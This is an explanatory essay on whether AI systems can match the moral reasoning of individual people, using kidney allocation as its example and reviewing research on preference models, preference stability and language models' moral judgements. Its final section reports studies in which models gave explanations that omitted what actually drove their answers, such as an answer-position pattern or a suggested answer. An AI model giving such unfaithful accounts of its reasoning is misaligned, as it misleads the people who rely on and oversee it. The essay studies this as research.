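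Keswani and colleagues accept that unfamiliar methods can catch human errors, though they note mixed evidence on whether people and AI do better together. They also agree that accuracy is among the most important grounds for trust, but not that it is enough. Their position is well supported as a description of what people want. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, conclude from a wide range of research that both performance and perceived morality affect trust in AI. In one study they review, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for systems such as Google Maps, and morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones. But Korteling and colleagues were arguing about what trust ought to rest on, and people's actual preferences can't refute their argument.

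### Whether anyone can score a moral decision

A better reply is that moral decisions often have no agreed measure of performance. Korteling and colleagues would test a system against "the set of values and goals for which the machine was designed", but that test can't show whether those were the right values.

This is a good reply about the choice between dependents and waiting time, but it doesn't cover everything a kidney system does. Developers can test the system's survival forecasts. They can also check that its recommendation stays the same when they swap the order of the two patients, and almost everyone would agree that a system that fails this check is faulty. Jacovi and colleagues suggest special sets of test cases for particular promises, such as a promise not to discriminate by race. Poor results on such tests could give people good reason to distrust a system long before they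 agreed on the hard cases.

Even these tests can involve moral choices. Jacovi and colleagues point out that there are several formal measures of fairness and that no system can satisfy all of them. One measure compares the rates at which different groups receive kidneys, while another compares how often the system makes errors for each group. People who agree that the system must be fair could therefore still disagree about whether it had passed.

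Similarity to human moral judgement also has to be measured. In the position paper's ranking task, the imaginary systems were equally good at matching the participant's own considered decisions. Matching decisions is a kind of performance, since a developer can count the matches. A critic could accept this measure for moral decisions and still ask why the reasoning should matter.

One answer is that knowing how an AI reasons helps people predict its verdicts in cases nobody has tested. Anyone who compared the earlier points formula with the physician's rule could have predicted that the two would disagree once patient B had a child. But this makes similar reasoning valuable only as evidence of future verdicts, and enough testing could replace that evidence. The physician would still want similar reasoning after exhaustive testing only if they cared about the AI's values or reasons for their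 own sake.

### When to delegate to an AI with different values

People already delegate to others whose values differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge fees their clients would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it is rational to do the same with an AI. In the model, a person considers how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the options open to it. She then compares the results she expects from its choices with those she expects from her own, judging both by her own values.

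If she must be willing to delegate every possible decision, the conditions are very demanding. Even when the AI shares her values, she must have what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust in its beliefs. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where E is her own expectation. If she learns that the AI expects patient A to gain at least ten years of life, she must then expect at least ten years too, and the same goes for everything else it might estimate. If its values may differ from hers, she must also come to agree with its preferences between possible actions once she knows what it believes and wants. In practice, this means almost perfect alignment.

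This appears to support Keswani and colleagues, at least for an AI that acts as someone's general stand-in. But the condition concerns only which actions are better, not how the AI works that out. An AI that always ranked the options correctly by that person's values would meet it, even if its methods were completely foreign to them.

An AI with quite different values can be good enough for one specific kind of task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the physician faces 100 pairs of patients. In 80 pairs, she thinks the kidney should go to whoever would live longer with it, and in the other 20 she thinks dependents should decide who gets it. She judges survival correctly 70% of the time and never overlooks dependents. The AI judges survival correctly 95% of the time but ignores dependents, so in those 20 pairs it picks the patient she favours only half the time.

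| Who decides | Survival pairs right, out of 80 | Dependents pairs right, out of 20 | Total right by the physician's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 56 | 20 | 76 |
| AI alone | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Physician with the AI's survival forecasts | 76 | 20 | 96 |

If she can only decide alone or delegate, she should delegate, even though the AI gives no weight to something she cares about. The answer changes if dependents should settle more than a third of the pairs, or if she thinks a mistake about dependents is more than twice as bad as a mistake about survival. If she has the time, she would do better still to use the AI's forecasts and make the moral choice herself.

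Better information doesn't always make up for different values. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. She opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box, but he is equally likely to value every outcome 4 points higher or 3 points lower than she does. If he decides for her, her average gain falls to about 1.92.

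In another example, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice would leave it shut. Bob can again rule out one value, and although his attitude to risk differs from hers, his choices earn her about $23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee for Bob and still recommend delegating, but the fee is larger than the gain.

Reach can matter as much as accuracy. An AI that searched a national registry might find a match for a patient the physician would otherwise have to turn away, and that benefit could outweigh some difference in values. But wider reach also gives a badly aligned AI more ways to do harm.

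This result shows that a person can rationally delegate to a system that doesn't reason as she does, but not that she will feel any trust when she does so. The calculation also requires her to know how much dependents matter to her compared with survival, and P8 changed position on dependents within a single interview. Because the calculation includes only the consequences of a decision, a physician who objects to a patient losing a kidney for a bad reason would have to treat that as a bad consequence in itself.

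### The cost of copying a person

Some critics argue that an AI built to reason like a person must be less accurate than one free to use any method. Keswani and colleagues reply that there is no reason in principle why it must be, and cite early work by Cousins and colleagues suggesting that accuracy does not always fall.

In the illustration, the loss of accuracy depends on what developers copy. A system that copied the physician's survival estimates along with her values would get 76 pairs right, while one that combined her values with better forecasts would get 96. Keswani and colleagues allow for the second system, because the user they want to copy has enough time and information. But its forecasts might come from calculations she could never follow, so the more a developer improves on her reasoning, the less the system's process resembles hers.

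Other critics say neural networks already think like people because the brain inspired their design. Keswani and colleagues answer that even the best networks work at different levels of abstraction from human reasoning. Even a general resemblance to the brain would not show whether a network treats one child and three children alike, as the physician does.

A more practical objection is that modelling one person takes too much data. Keswani and colleagues propose starting with narrow tasks, where fewer considerations matter, and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. Asking for reasons relies on people's self-knowledge, which Korteling and colleagues doubt. Keswani and colleagues concede that people sometimes misdescribe their own reasoning, but cite evidence that asking them is more accurate than many alternatives. If the physician says that she ignores criminal records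 and her choices suggest otherwise, the developer has to find out which of the two she wants the system to follow.

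## How a model of someone's moral judgement is built, and where it misses their reasoning

Developers usually build a small model of a person's moral judgement from the person's choices, without asking for reasons. They show the person many pairs of patients, record which patient in each pair the person gives the kidney to, and have a computer find a formula that reproduces those choices. This method predicts choices well but is worse at capturing how people reach them, partly because the standard formula cannot represent some of the ways people say they reason.

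### Fitting a formula to choices

The standard formula gives each patient a score, which economists call a utility. It multiplies each feature of the patient by a weight and adds up the results:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

If x₁ is the number of dependents, w₁ is how much each dependent counts. The two patients' scores then give the probability that the person will choose patient A over patient B:

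P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two patients have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the person's choice. A one-point lead raises a patient's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The computer searches for the weights that make the person's recorded choices most probable.

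Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, applied the method to kidney exchanges, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the researchers wanted to use people's moral judgements to choose between them.

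Researchers first asked 100 people which features of a patient a policy for allocating kidneys should consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then judged all 28 possible pairs of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy apart from their kidneys or had skin cancer in remission. Participants chose the young, healthy patient who rarely drank in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6% of theirs.

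From these answers, the researchers calculated a score for each patient. The top patient scored 1, and the runner-up, who differed only in having had cancer, scored 0.24. Each score is the exponential of a utility, so the same model can be written using scores: the chance of choosing a patient is their score divided by the sum of both scores. People should therefore prefer the top patient about 81% of the time. As Freedman and colleagues point out, the gap between the scores shows only that few people would choose the other way. It doesn't show that people think the top patient's life is worth four times as much.

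In simulations, the ordinary algorithm found matches for about 62% of each kind of patient. When it used the scores to break ties, it matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. The results barely changed when the researchers made the gaps between the scores tiny but kept their order. For this purpose, the model only had to rank patients as people would, regardless of how people arrived at their ranking.

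### Three choices that no weights can fit

Suppose a person uses a simple rule to decide which of two patients gets a kidney. If one patient would gain at least five more years of life than the other, that patient gets the kidney. If the gap is smaller, the kidney goes to the patient who has any dependents. A developer who doesn't know the rule records three of the person's choices and tries to find a weight *y* for each year gained and a weight *d* for each dependent.

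| First patient | Second patient | Person's choice | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years, no dependents | 8 years, 1 dependent | First | 7y > d |
| 12 years, no dependents | 10 years, 1 dependent | Second | d > 2y |
| 15 years, no dependents | 8 years, 4 dependents | First | 7y > 4d |

The first two rows together require 7y to be greater than 2y, so *y* must be positive. According to the second row, one dependent is worth more than two years of life. According to the third, four dependents are worth less than seven years, so one is worth less than 1.75 years. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so the computer will get at least one of the three choices wrong or rate its two options equally.

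The person cares only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. If the developer recodes dependents as yes or no, weights of 1 for each year and 4 for having dependents fit all three choices. The scores are 15 to 12, 12 to 14 and 15 to 12, and the model gives the person's choices probabilities of 95%, 88% and 95%.

The model now has decision similarity with the person on these pairs, but it still lacks process similarity. In the third pair, it gives the second patient four points for having dependents, which isn't enough to close the gap. The person saw a gap of seven years and decided without considering dependents. A faithful explanation of the model would be that it treats having dependents as worth four extra years of life, but the person could honestly say they never made that trade.

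More choices of this kind would not reveal the difference. If the developer raises the weight for dependents to 4.5, the model will match the rule on every pair for which the rule gives an answer, as long as the years gained are whole numbers.

### How people explained their choices

The person in this example is a simplified version of P4, one of the 20 people in the kidney interviews. P4 put years of life first and considered dependents "only if the first factor is close".

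In those interviews, Keswani and colleagues gave each participant three pairs of patients and encouraged them to explain their reasoning as they chose. The first pair set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated features in other ways that a fixed weight per unit can't express.

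People often began by discarding information, which the researchers call pruning. Most ignored the patients' weekly working hours, which they thought irrelevant. Seven also ignored small differences in features they did care about. P18, for instance, disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time and based the decision on life expectancy instead. Some ignored a feature once both patients had passed a certain threshold. P18 saw no need to distinguish between one dependent and two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations".

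The remaining features usually formed a hierarchy of importance. P4 worked down it in order. P3 was more flexible, valuing waiting time but willing to overrule it for a newly listed patient with only a year to live.

In hard cases, participants mainly decided in one of two ways. Eight relied on a single prominent feature, though not always the same one. In the third pair, P5 chose the patient who would gain more years, while P13 chose the one who had waited longer. Four participants, including P4, gave the patients points. P15 counted three points for one patient and two for the other, but said that dependents and years of life should weigh more than the rest. Scoring patients this way is close to what the standard formula does, so the formula describes some people's reasoning some of the time.

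For other people, the importance of a feature depended on the rest of the case. P2 and P11 thought child dependents mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for this to be likely. P17 gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second because the patients in the third were more alike in other ways. A weighted sum can't represent this because its weights are the same for every pair.

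After the three pairs, the researchers showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies and asked how well each matched their own. Many chose weighting features and adding them up, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Some also seemed to describe the policy they would recommend rather than how they had just decided. The researchers learned more from the reasons people gave while choosing. A developer who only asked people to describe their method might therefore conclude that the standard formula was fine.

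Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six lacked confidence in their judgements. P13 first said working hours shouldn't matter, then began to count them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. P14 said of one choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Several wanted to know more about the patients and said the answers might change their minds.

Three choices are too few to confirm that anyone followed the method they described, but a developer who used only their choices would have missed most of this.

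### The same person on another day

When developers fit a formula to someone's choices, they assume that the person has settled preferences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by giving people the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order.

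In the larger of their two studies, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people. Participants almost never changed their answers on three easy pairs of patients, but on three hard pairs they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

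People don't seem to have changed their answers through carelessness. On that pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. They also wavered more when the weights fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that these were close calls for them.

The Bradley-Terry formula can represent a close call as, for example, a 60% chance that someone chooses patient A and a 40% chance that they choose B. But it treats this as random variation around fixed weights, and the weights themselves may change. Close calls also reveal the most about where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other, so the answers developers most need are the least reliable.

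Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's way of deciding changed between sessions by fitting a separate model to each person's session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. One person's decisions on different days therefore appear to be only slightly more alike than the decisions of two different people.

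That comparison is a little unfair, because each model of the same person learned from only one session, while the models of different people used all their sessions. The researchers also simulated participants who always followed one ordered rule, and the single-session models still agreed on only 89% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement within a person could therefore come from fitting models to so few answers, but the rest suggests that some people do change how they decide.

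*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. People gave different answers to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their answers were most consistent when one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. Models fitted to sessions further apart agreed less, which suggests that people's judgements changed gradually as well as varying at random. The models' error rates were 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable.

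Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while other people's changes looked random. Developers should treat these changes differently. Someone who thought harder about dependents and decided that they shouldn't count would presumably want the model to change too, but someone who was just tired in the second session would not. Choices alone may not show which has happened, since a person may start using fewer features because they have worked out what matters or because they are bored with the survey. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average of them or something else.

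Even a person who is indifferent between two patients poses a problem. They could choose patient A on Monday and patient B on Tuesday without changing their values, but the choice matters a great deal to the patients.

### Models designed to follow people's reasoning

In September 2025, Cousins and colleagues proposed what they call cognitively faithful models, which replace the fixed weights with more flexible editing functions that turn each feature's value into points. One function might give the same number of points for any number of dependents above zero. Another might ignore criminal records, and a third might give fewer points for each extra year of life than for the year before. The model then combines the points for each patient and compares the totals. In the worked example, the developer had to recode dependents as yes or no by hand, but this kind of model can learn the recoding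 from the person's choices.

The researchers derive this structure from five axioms, or basic assumptions about how people choose:

- **Complementarity:** the order in which the two patients appear makes no difference.
- **Weak transitivity:** the probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
- **Codomain span:** for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some possible rival against whom the person would choose that patient with that probability. This is a technical condition that the proof needs.
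- **Noninteractive compositionality:** if two features of a patient change, their joint effect follows from the effect of each change alone.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** the same holds except for certain context features, which can alter how the other features count.

The first four axioms lead to this formula:

P(A over B) = σ(the sum over all features i of hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ))

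Here hᵢ is the editing function for feature i, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If each editing function just multiplies its feature by a weight, and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, the result is the standard formula. The fifth axiom relaxes the fourth by letting an editing function depend on the context. This allows for people like P2 and P11, who counted dependents only in certain circumstances.

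To test the models, the researchers used answers from 55 of Boerstler and colleagues' participants, who gave more than 300 each on average. They also wrote rules based on the interviews for five simulated decision-makers and generated 1,000 choices from each. They fitted a separate model to each person, real or simulated, using 70% of the choices, and measured how often it predicted the rest correctly. The table compares the better-performing version of the new model with some of the ten alternatives they tried.

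| Model | First study, 15 people | Second study, 40 people | Five simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively faithful model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum of features | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the new model tied with the weighted sum in one study and beat it by one percentage point in the other. Differences between individuals were much larger. So a model that people can read doesn't have to predict worse than an opaque one. But scores this close can't show which model, if either, describes how a person thinks.

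The researchers gave the simulated decision-makers thresholds, ordered rules and other shortcuts, so none of them used a plain weighted sum. A weighted sum still predicted 85% of their choices.

The new model is useful mainly for the patterns it reveals in a person's choices. For one participant in the first study, extra decades of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent mattered far more than the second. The new model captured both patterns and predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for a weighted sum, which captured neither. These patterns resemble what people said in the interviews, which makes them more believable, but nobody asked this participant whether the description was right.

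The researchers could check what the computer learned from the simulated decision-makers because they had written the rules themselves. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, with some random noise added. The editing functions that the computer learned jumped at the first dependent and after six years of waiting. This is good evidence that the method can recover a person's rule if the model can express that kind of rule.

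Some common rules are not. An editing function handles one patient at a time, so it can't ignore a feature because the difference between two patients is small, as seven interviewees did. Suppose the person in the worked example adds a third step. If the gap in years is less than five and neither patient has dependents, the kidney goes to whoever has waited longer. Now consider three patients without dependents:

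- Ann would gain 15 years and has waited one year.
- Ben would gain 12 years and has waited two.
- Cal would gain 9 years and has waited three.

The person chooses Ben over Ann and Cal over Ben, because each gap is only three years and the winner has waited longer. But they choose Ann over Cal, because that gap is six years. No scoring system can reproduce all three choices, since Ben would have to outscore Ann, Cal outscore Ben and Ann outscore Cal. The axioms rule out such circular choices.

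One of the five simulated decision-makers also used a rule that compares the patients directly, by counting how many features favoured each one. This was the only decision-maker for whom the new model did not beat both the weighted sum and the neural network.

Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people break the axioms, which they say describe the process a person would prefer to follow without constraints. As with the tired physician, developers have to decide which version of the person to copy. Someone who saw the circle in their choices might be embarrassed and want a model that avoided it. Someone else might stand by all three choices, and a model that "corrected" them would then be less like that person and, in their own view, no better.

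### Which level of reasoning should match

P8 complained in the interviews that AI doesn't "think like me", but as Keswani and colleagues note in the position paper, people could describe their thinking at many levels, from neural activity to the values that shape a decision, and cognitive scientists have never agreed on which is right. They suggest focusing on people's conscious reasoning about the features of a particular decision, because users often look for overlap between the factors they consider and those the AI weighs. They also expect the best level to vary. A radiologist might care about details of an image, while a doctor in general internal medicine might care more about test results and the patient's situation.

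For kidney allocation, their suggestion seems right. A description of neural activity is too detailed for anyone to recognise as their own. General values are too vague, because P5 and P13 could both believe in helping those who benefit most and those who have waited longest, and still give the kidney to different patients. A description between these levels covers which considerations count, when they count and which takes priority when they conflict. People can recognise such a description and object to it. P18, for example, could object to a model that gave a second child as much weight as the first, even if it had always predicted P18's choices correctly.

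The match can't be much more precise than people's own reasoning. Most interviewees couldn't put numbers on their weights, so there may be no fact about whether P7 counts the transplant's chance of success twice or two and a half times as much as dependents. A model needs some number, but the developer shouldn't present it as a finding about P7.

It is harder to say whether the points model in the worked example matches the reasoning of the person who follows the ordered rule. Both use years and dependents, and both treat dependents as a yes-or-no matter. That may be enough for someone who just wants an AI to take the right things into account. It would not satisfy someone who believes that a large gain in years of life should never be traded against anything else. The developer will have to ask people what they care about, because how close the match must be depends partly on that.

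Researchers can also look for such differences without relying on people's own accounts of their reasoning. Keswani and colleagues suggest using information boards, which hide each fact about a case until the participant chooses to reveal it. Someone who follows the ordered rule could reveal the years gained, see a gap of seven and decide without looking at dependents. Someone who adds up points would need to look at both. They also suggest changing a feature that people say matters and checking whether their choices change as expected. The third pair in the worked example, which raises the number of dependents from one to four, is a test of this kind.

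No single test is conclusive. A person might reveal the number of dependents out of curiosity and then ignore it. Eye tracking, which the researchers also propose, has the same weakness. The researchers would be more confident in a description of someone's reasoning if several methods supported it.

Sometimes the methods will disagree, as when the physician says she ignores criminal records but her choices suggest otherwise. Keswani and colleagues propose showing people such conflicts and asking whether to change the model or the decisions. This seems better than letting the developer choose, but it may change how people think. The model would then match reasoning they adopted partly in response to it.

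## Whether language models judge as people do and explain themselves truthfully

Most people who encounter AI moral judgement today do so through a chatbot that nobody has fitted to their own choices. The language models behind chatbots mostly agree with people on easy moral cases but often disagree on contested ones, where people would most want an AI that judges as they do. These models can also produce a human-sounding reason for almost any verdict. If the physician asked a chatbot about patients A and B, she would get a recommendation and a fluent explanation, but little evidence that the explanation described how the chatbot reached its recommendation.

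### Nine models and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models kidney cases that people had already judged in three earlier studies. They presented the results in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

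When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They matched people less well on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favoured patients with more, but stopped matching people once the patients' ages and drinking habits differed too.

The models differed more from people when one feature favoured one patient and another feature favoured the other. The researchers used the eight imaginary patients from Freedman and colleagues' study and found that people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the rare drinker over the frequent one whatever the patients' age or health. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People usually did too, but might choose the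 older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two of the Gemini models reproduced the human ranking exactly.

On cases from Boerstler and colleagues' study, the models matched people when over 90% of people agreed, but in contested cases they often chose the patient that most people did not. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work after the transplant, while people gave more to waiting time and obesity. Most of the kidney interviewees had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, so P8's fear that an AI would prioritise the wrong things was reasonable.

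The researchers also let the models flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People often took this option, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. Further training on people's choices, known as fine-tuning, made some models flip the coin more often, but over 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

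It's unclear how much of this indecision an AI should copy. In *Who gets the kidney?*, an article for Penn State's news service (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggested that people may flip the coin because "they don't want to accept agency". P3 wanted a computer to do the cold maths for much the same reason. A computer that shared P3's reluctance would resemble P3 more closely but wouldn't help P3 decide.

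The study also compares the answers of many people with repeated answers from a single model. Across one set of 14 cases, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from the models, depending on the model. But people who disagree with one another may each have a firm view. If some put age first and others put drinking first, their combined answers can look as if they balance the two, even if no individual does. Eight of the 20 kidney interviewees relied on a single prominent feature in hard cases, so a model that always puts age first might resemble some individuals fairly well.

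Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would put many cases to the same system, so the crowd is the right comparison. This is a good answer for a system that serves a public. But cognitive alignment with one physician requires the model to match her, and the models did not recover a person's preferences when shown a few of that person's choices.

### Agreement on easy cases

Other studies report much closer agreement. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models come closer to people's preferences in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that models turn people's mild preferences into near certainties.

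Newer models may not be more human-like, either. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which training raw models to be helpful assistants made them worse at mimicking people, and the effect grew with each generation. The study covered human behaviour in general, so moral judgement could be an exception.

A close match between models and people can also depend on which cases researchers choose. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 was known to match people closely. They changed the meaning of each by altering a few words. For example, a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners" became one to release "rightfully convicted prisoners". Then 374 Americans and four models rated either the original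 or the altered version from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. The table shows the results for all 30 scenarios. A correlation of 1 would mean a model's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with people's.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
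|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

CENTAUR is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments. It did no better than the original, so training on human answers does not guarantee human-like judgement in new cases.

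The near-perfect correlations for the original wording are less impressive than they look, because people's average rating of every original scenario was either above 2.3 or below −1.9. A model needed only to tell obviously good acts from obviously bad ones. The new wording produced more ratings near the middle, where agreement is harder, and some very odd scenarios, including one in which a man stops his wife "from leaving earth or interacting with aliens". Some of the drop in correlation may therefore come from the test rather than the models, though this doesn't explain the models' mistake in the prisoner example.

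In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 longer dilemmas to ChatGPT 4 and Claude Sonnet. In earlier studies, 1,675 Persian-English bilinguals had answered the same dilemmas. Some were classics, such as pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save five workers, and others were closer to ordinary life, such as lying on a résumé. Both models chose whatever produced the best total outcome in some scenarios, as many people expect an AI to do, but followed moral rules in others. People can also change their answers from case to case, but their reasons can be quite different from the models'.

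Most tests of newer models don't compare their judgements with people's. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. All five gave the same verdict on 79. When Madur reworded ten scenarios without changing their meaning, each model gave the same verdict as before on at least nine. This consistency is reassuring, but a model that ignored small changes of wording altogether would pass this test and fail Schröder and colleagues'.

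How a question is asked still affects recent models' moral judgements. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that the answer format biased the moral verdicts of all 23 model set-ups it tested. GPT-5.6-Luna, running without step-by-step reasoning, leaned towards the affirmative verdict even after the researchers balanced the wording and order of the options.

### The same verdict on different grounds

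The physician's rule and the points formula both gave the kidney to patient A, for different reasons. Researchers can look for similar differences between language models and people by asking for more than a verdict. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The study compared people's ratings from an earlier study with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b.

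The table shows how much the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| What was rated | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

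People and models all judged the physician who spoke up more favourably. But people also suspected the physician of more spite and saw no greater wish to help, whereas every model judged the physician to be more helpful. Someone who approves of a whistleblower despite doubting their motives would not recognise their own reasoning in a model that approves because the whistleblower is kind.

These ratings don't show how people or models reached their verdicts, because each gave their views on motive and character together. But a study that compared only the verdicts would have missed a large difference.

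### Benchmarks that score the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores reasoning directly. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for good reasoning. A criterion might require the reasoning to identify a person who could be harmed, or to explain why one consideration outweighs another. Another language model checks which criteria a model's reasoning meets. To test fairness, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost equally (0.53 and 0.55). The benchmark can therefore reward good reasoning without favouring a verdict.

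The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. On average, they met 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on weighing considerations logically. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning about whether chess students should use an AI tutor left out the risk that relying on it would weaken their own play and hurt their tournament results.

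Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates models because it compares different tasks. The experts listed everything a good answer should consider, while the models just answered. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the experts' considerations and GPT-5.4 covered 88%, compared with scores of 71% and 68% for their ordinary answers. They also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's rule about generality.

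This is convincing evidence that models can identify which considerations matter. It is weaker evidence that they can weigh them, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, covered 86% of the considerations but scored only 54% for its ordinary answers. A physician who must choose between a patient with dependents and one who has waited longer already knows that both considerations matter, but still has to decide how much weight to give each.

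Neither study tests whether a model reasons like its user. The criteria describe what philosophers think good reasoning should include, and many users don't reason that way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models with typical human adults, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. About 86% of the models' answers fell in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of people's. Roughly half of people's reasoning is at stage four, which is mainly about following rules.

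Language models also did the sorting in that study, and they may have mistaken polished writing for advanced reasoning. But in some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, the advanced-sounding reasons often did not match the action the model chose. All these benchmarks score text, so they can't show that the text describes what produced the verdict.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

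Suppose a language model recommends patient A over patient B and cites A's three dependents. A tester adds an old criminal conviction to A's file, and the model switches to B. If its new explanation mentions only B's seven-year wait, it has left out the conviction that changed its decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness through tests of this kind, which don't require the tester to see inside the model. An explanation passes if it mentions the added factor when that factor changed the decision and leaves it out when it made no difference.

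Models often fail to explain themselves truthfully. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In one study, researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position in new questions, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. In another study, researchers added a suggested answer to the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

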